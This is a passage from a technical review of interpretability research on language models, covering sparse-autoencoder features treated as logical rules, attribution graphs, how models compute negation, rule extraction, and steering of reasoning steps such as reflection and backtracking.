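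SAL = ⅓ Σ_y KL(ρ_y ‖ m), where KL(ρ ‖ m) = Σ_b ρ_b log₂(ρ_b / m_b)

The index b runs over the bars of the histogram. The score is zero when the histograms are identical. If no two histograms overlap, m is a third of ρ wherever ρ isn't zero, so the score reaches its maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.201, with most strict rules at probabilities above 0.8 and most noise at low probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.058 because most of its rules had high probabilities regardless of class.

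Wu and colleagues compared these scores with the models' error rates on mathematics after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The best fit was

error = exp(−4.25 · SAL^1.09)

The formula gives an error rate of about 82% for a SAL of 0.06 and 48% for a SAL of 0.20. It accounted for 98.5% of the variation among the seven models, and 87% when Wu and colleagues predicted each model's result from the other six.

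This formula predicts how accurate a model will be after training, not how much it will improve, and a model that started out better may simply stay ahead. Ranking the seven models by their accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, before training gave the correct order of average accuracy afterwards, while SAL swapped two neighbouring models. SAL's advantage is that it doesn't require problems with known answers. The relationship may not hold more widely, because only seven models were tested and four of them belong to the Qwen family.

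The study is also purely correlational. A solution that contains "√4" will often contain "2", so the features for both can be active because of the words in the text, even if neither feature affects the other. Wu and colleagues chose not to test whether removing the conditions made the conclusion disappear, partly because another rule might still produce it, as "1 + 1" also leads to "2". Researchers could instead activate the conditions and check whether the conclusion appears, which would avoid that objection.

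### Tracing two-step recall

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions on a two-step inference. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others. To build the graph, they replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its input.

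In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. We could write the inference as two rules, "if Dallas, then Texas" and "if Texas and Capital, then Austin", but the model learned these links itself. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step inference with a memorized association.

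An attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas a rule should apply whenever its conditions hold. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out that these graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, without explaining why. Around the same time, Kamath and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation* by attributing attention to pairs of features, one on the current token and one on the earlier token. They used the method to study, among other things, how models recognise antonyms and check whether an answer is correct.

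### How models compute "not"

Negation makes a good test because logic defines it exactly. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues studied it in Gemma-2-27B using invented words, so that the model couldn't rely on facts learned in training. They could reverse the model's handling of negation using a small set of SAE features at layer 10. These features responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", so they do more than detect a particular word. Removing features from early layers weakened the later representations by about 40%, which suggests that the model also carries the information in other ways.

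The translation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also provide causal evidence. Besides SAE features, the researchers tested a negation direction, the average difference between activations for negative and positive sentences. Across the four main languages, a direction computed from English sentences added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Random directions typically had no effect. In 44 cases, the models had translated a Chinese negative with an antonym or a prefix, as in "unwilling". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases.

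But these models don't seem to handle negation by working out whether a statement is true and then flipping the answer, as a solver would. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 first combined the negation with information about the relation in the sentence, then passed the result to the final token. *How Language Models Process Negation* identifies two mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One suppresses the negated concept. The other, which is more prominent, builds a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Double negatives would be a useful further test, since logical negation cancels out when applied twice.

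Tariq and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small relied on which words were present and did little better than guessing on their artificial tasks. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces the same model's handling of negation to specific components by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Both findings can be right, because components that respond to "not" may still fail to produce the correct conclusion.

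### Rules read from attention weights

Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained an SAE on each head's output, then calculated from the model's weights how pairs of input features affected each output feature. They found rules of three kinds:

- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one pattern follows another, even with other words between them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
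- **Absence rules** suppress a feature when a particular pattern is present. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" no longer promotes "English".
- **Counting rules** depend on how often a pattern occurs.

Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. One feature in GPT-2 Small is active when "://" appears before "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" is also present. An attention head can produce this rule because it takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values, where a token's value is how much it raises or lowers the feature. Each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its attention score. As an example with invented numbers, suppose "://" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, each "twitter" has a score of 1 and a value of −1, and one neutral token has a score and value of 0.

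| Copies of "twitter" | Weighted average | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 |

The same competition can therefore produce a counting rule, in which the feature stays active until the third "twitter". When Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of distracting words into real texts, the average strength of the affected features fell with each copy. Someone who looked only at the texts that most strongly activate the web address feature would probably miss the exception for "twitter". Such exceptions are common, although the paper puts the share of features with a distractor at over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places.

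About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the descriptions got worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts on which a feature was strongest from 100 on which it was inactive, and weak activations were left out. These rules are closer to the model's computation than Wu and colleagues' rules, because they come from the model's weights and not just from which features occur together. They are still approximations, since each rule uses one feature per token, whereas attention can depend on many features at once.

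### Rules that imitate a network

Other methods learn rules that predict a network's output. Such a rule can be accurate even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose we add a neuron D to the small network at the start of this section. D isn't connected to h or C, but it happens to be active in exactly the same cases as A. The rule "if D, then C" will never fail on these data. But switching on D by itself will leave C off, because D has no influence on it.

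*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) extracts rules from convolutional image classifiers. The filters in a network's last convolutional layer respond to visual patterns. For every image, the method marks each filter as active or inactive, using a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of the filter's response. A rule-learning program then finds rules that predict an image's class from its active and inactive filters, and another procedure names the filters by comparing their responses with labelled objects. One rule is "if Bathtub and not Bed, then Bathroom", with a further learned exception.

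The table shows how well the rules worked. Agreement is the share of images that the rules and the original network assigned to the same class, and rule size is the total number of conditions.

| Images | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Agreement | Rule size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of scene | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 |
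| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 |

When the network classified ten kinds of room, the rules disagreed with it more than half the time. Training the network to use fewer filters for each class halved the size of the rules but raised agreement only to 49%. Turning each filter's response into a yes or no discards information that the network uses, and Padalkar and colleagues think more is lost as more filters have to represent more classes.

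The rules can also replace the layers after the last convolutional layer. The new system then follows the rules, but a separate program applies them, as in ActivationReasoning. Users could also add their own rules. Padalkar and colleagues suggest adding a beach class with the rule "if Sand and Water, then Beach", provided that the network already has filters for sand and water.

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapted this method to transformers that process images. Its system, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's final classification layer with a sparse layer inspired by SAEs. Training pushes each neuron's output in this layer towards 0 or 1, keeps most of the neurons inactive, and makes images of the same class produce similar patterns. The rules use these neurons as conditions.

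NeSyViT classified images about five percentage points more accurately than the standard transformer. The new training changed the representations, so this result doesn't show that the standard transformer followed similar rules. It also doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement. Researchers could test that by putting an ordinary classifier on top of the same sparse layer.

### Writing a new rule into a language model

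None of these studies edited a language model's weights to add a new rule between SAE features. Kalajdzievski's method for building implications into models comes close, but it links a concept to a behaviour rather than one SAE feature to another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited weights to change facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This resembles the rule "if Eiffel Tower, then Rome", but the edit targets the activation for a particular subject, not an SAE feature.

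Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge rule is added to an MLP layer as a single neuron, and its three conditions have perpendicular directions of length 1. The neuron adds up the conditions' strengths, subtracts 2.5 and replaces negative results with zero. If each condition has a strength of 1, the neuron outputs 0.5 and can add the Golden Gate Bridge direction to the activation. If only two conditions are present at that strength, it outputs zero. But feature strengths vary, and Bridge alone at a strength of 3 would also produce 0.5. To prevent this, extra neurons would have to limit each strength to 1 before the new neuron added them up.

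The three conditions may also occur at different tokens. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so attention would first have to bring the information together. Even then, the edit might affect unrelated texts because real feature directions overlap. The later layers also might not use the new conclusion. Researchers could test whether they do by asking the edited model questions that require a further inference from it, such as which strait the bridge crosses.

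## Features for kinds of reasoning step

A rule doesn't have to supply a conclusion. It can instead choose the kind of step the model takes next and leave the content to the model. For example, a program might have these rules:

- If Answer and not Checked, then promote checking.
- If Mistake, then promote backtracking, which means abandoning the current approach for another.

These rules contain no facts about bridges or flags, so the same two rules could be used for both geometry and tax law. But they lack the guarantee that forward chaining provides, because a model may check its answer badly.

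### Finding and steering the steps

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for features of this kind in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They split its solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activation at the end of each step. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or other. They averaged the decoder directions of features specific to reflection to get a reflection vector w.

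For a vector w of length 1, the steering formula is

h′ = h ± w(w · h)

The product w · h measures how much of w the activation h already contains. Subtracting that part from h removes it and suppresses the behaviour, while adding it doubles it and amplifies the behaviour. If w is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), suppression gives (0, 4) and amplification gives (6, 4). Neither operation would change an activation of (0, 4), whereas ActivationReasoning's formula would still change it.

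The table shows the number of steps of each kind on two tests outside mathematics.

| Test | Kind of step | Suppressed | Unsteered | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Reflection | 45.4 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Backtracking | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | Reflection | 26.0 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | Backtracking | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

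More reflection doesn't always improve answers. In one example, the model re-examined its work two, four or six times depending on the steering, and gave the same correct answer each time. Zhang and colleagues also found a "confidence" vector by searching for features that made the model's next-token predictions more certain. On the AIME25 mathematics competition, this vector cut reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in 30. When they learned a separate mix of three confidence vectors for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points and the model used 13.69% fewer tokens.

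In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated verbal from symbolic features. For each of 100 problems from the MathOAI dataset, GPT-4.1 wrote one solution in words ("simplify each term with the same base") and one in equations. They scored every feature by the average absolute difference between its strengths in the two versions. A feature for commas scores low because it is about equally active in both. They then picked a high-scoring feature and added its decoder direction while the model solved new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

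| Model | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3 and 4 | MMLU, high-school maths | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 60.3 → 62.7 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 24.8 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 76.3 | 78.6 → 83.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 88.0 → 90.7 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 51.1 → 52.2 | 60.2 → 62.6 |

The largest gain, 4.8 points, is on MathOAI, which also supplied the problems used to find the features. The GSM8K test had 300 questions, so a gain of three points is nine more correct answers. Li and colleagues used the same 300 questions to look for good features and steering strengths. They also computed a steering direction directly from the differences between verbal and symbolic activations. With the DeepSeek model, this direction matched or beat the SAE feature on three of the four tests, so the SAE may not be necessary.

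Verbal and symbolic reasoning are ways of writing a solution, and either could contain a check or a deduction. The steering stays on throughout the answer, so the method has no means of determining when a particular step would help.

### Deciding which step comes next

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a system that does make this decision, using an explicit rule. It pairs a base model with a version of the same model trained to reason. An SAE with only 5 to 15 features, trained on the average activation of each sentence, sorts the reasoning model's steps into categories. The system then produces each token as follows:

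1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system outputs it.
2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation, and the system selects the strongest category.
3. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model chooses the token.

The vectors are not SAE decoder directions. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two disagreed. They measured success by the share of the gap between the models that the system closed:

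(system − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with the system. Its reasoning version scored 97.2%, so the system closed about 94% of the gap. Over three mathematics tests, the system closed an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. The average was only about 8% for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, or 11% including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform.

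The choice of category matters. In two of the pairs, replacing the selected category with a random one reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The system has to run the reasoning model at every token to decide what the base model should do, so it is more useful for studying what training adds than for controlling a model in practice.

Promoting a reasoning step may also require a vector trained for the purpose. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a backtracking direction computed from a base model's activations caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

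Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used a learned controller instead. They found SAE features for five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. For each strategy, they kept the features that promoted words typical of it, tested each feature on 50 partly written solutions, and chose the one that most often produced the strategy. After the model gave a wrong answer, they inserted "wait" to make it continue, and the controller, a trained router, picked a strategy to steer towards. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each method corrected.

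| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, "wait" only | 21 | 1 | 6 |
| – with router and steering | 33 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, "wait" only | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| – with router and steering | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The average gain over "wait" is seven points, measured as a percentage of the answers that were already wrong. The paper calls this an improvement in accuracy, but for a model that gets 80% of questions right, correcting another 7% of its errors would raise overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. A real controller also wouldn't have labels showing which answers were wrong, and steering the model to reconsider a correct answer could make it wrong.

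### Reasoning or the words that go with it

The main objection to all these systems is that a feature may respond to the words that usually accompany a step, such as "wait", rather than to the step itself. Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions: it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, it stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases like "therefore", and it responds the same way when the reasoning is reworded.

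A made-up example shows why an SAE might represent words like "wait" rather than the reasoning. Suppose "wait" adds a component of length 1 along one direction, while the reasoning adds a component of the same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, or 0.1 along each. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty lowers every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any that would fall below zero to zero. With λ = 0.4, the "wait" feature keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning features drop to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised dictionary, but not for SAE training as a whole.

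For the word-insertion test, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. They inserted, for example, three single words or one three-word phrase, and measured the effect on each feature as

d = (average strength after insertion − average strength before) / standard deviation

An effect counted as large if it was 0.8 or more, medium if it was from 0.5 up to 0.8, and small if it was from 0.2 up to 0.5. The table shows how many of the 100 features fell into each group for three models, with solutions to difficult mathematics problems as the reasoning text.

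| Model | Large | Medium | Small | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

The headline range of 45% to 90% includes the small effects. It is also based on whichever way of inserting the words affected each feature most, which raises the figures.

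For 248 of the features that hardly responded to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected and tried to show that it detected something other than reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature at more than half its maximum strength, and rewrote reasoning passages so that the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Typical triggers were openings like "Let's break down" and "We are given". None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

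This is strong evidence against taking the labels at face value, but the test is very strict. It shows that a feature can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary text. ActivationReasoning's colour detectors would also fail a determined search for counterexamples, since they usually miss "like a banana" on Gemma. The candidates were also features for reasoning in general, and a feature for something narrower, such as backtracking, might do better.

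Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features. They describe the changes in benchmark scores as minimal, but two of the features caused large drops on GPQA, from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%, and the third lowered the score to 33.3%. On AIME, two features lowered the score from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%, and one left it unchanged. They tried only one steering strength, twice the feature's maximum, which may have been too strong.

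Their results don't rule out that information about reasoning is spread over many features. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found some support for this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* They copied features from runs whose prompts contained step-by-step solutions into runs whose prompts did not. This made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B, though not reliably in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The useful information was not confined to the features that differed most between the two prompts.

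Rewards can introduce a similar ambiguity. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes features that separate high-reward from low-reward solutions, but raises the question of what the separation measures. The title suggests that the features may reflect whether a solution is complete.

### Reading longer passages

An SAE that reads more than one token at a time may depend less on particular words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average it receives, while the Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which rewards information that the two chunks share. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes a whole reasoning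 step together with the steps before it.

To test features for reasoning, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro write passages that each contained one of five reasoning patterns, such as backtracking or planning. They chose one feature for each pattern and set its threshold so that it was active in at most 5% of ordinary documents. For each pattern, DeepSeek then rewrote 100 held-out passages in two ways. One version kept the pattern without its telltale words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another," and the other kept the words without the pattern, as in "Please wait by the entrance."

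A feature can recognise backtracking without telltale words. Mean-Chunk detected it in 66% of the passages that lacked them, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected it in under 5%, no more than the false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary text.

The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs, though, because the rewrites removed the words that had activated the token-level features, and nobody searched for the chunk-level feature's triggers in the same way. Mean-Chunk therefore hasn't passed Ma and colleagues' test, and it still misses a third of the passages.

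Backtracking may also be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues' overall score covers all five patterns and averages how often a detector finds a pattern without its usual words and how often it correctly rejects text that has only those words. A detector that never responded would score 50%. The standard token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and versions that combine the Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk objectives scored between 59% and 64%.

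### What a procedure can rely on

Features that track words are a greater problem for a rule's conditions than for its effects. In the rule "if Answer and not Checked, then promote checking", the Checked feature might respond to the phrase "let me verify". If the model substitutes its answer back into the equation without using that phrase, the feature stays inactive and the rule promotes a second check. If the model writes "let me verify" but doesn't check, the feature activates and the rule doesn't promote checking, so a wrong answer can go uncorrected. A chunk-level feature might avoid some of these errors, but it describes a whole passage, while the program has to act at the next step.

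A feature that only makes the model produce the right word may be enough to promote a step. Zhang and colleagues added their vectors after the model's last layer, at the token that ends a step. No later layer processes the change, so its only direct effect is on the choice of the next token. If that token is "Wait", the model receives it as input and may then re-examine its work.

Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords. On AIME problems, steering with the features produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases, compared with 41% when they raised the probabilities of the keywords and 43% when they inserted a written instruction. In one example, raising the probability of "another" made the model write "another value" and carry on as before, while the SAE feature made it try a different approach. But their main experiments steered at the last layer, so the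 difference in those experiments may come from adjusting the whole vocabulary instead of a few keywords. Features from layers between about layer 20 and the last layer of Qwen3-8B also worked well, and in those cases the layers that followed could respond to the change.

As with other kinds of steering, it makes sense to choose features by their effect on the output. When Fang and colleagues selected candidate features by the words they promoted, 61% could control a strategy in the DeepSeek model and 52% could in Qwen3-8B. Of the candidates selected by their activity on the keywords, only 33% and 27% could. To test a rule's conditions, a program might do better to have a second language model read the written reasoning and report whether it contains a check. None of these studies compares that simpler controller with one that reads features.
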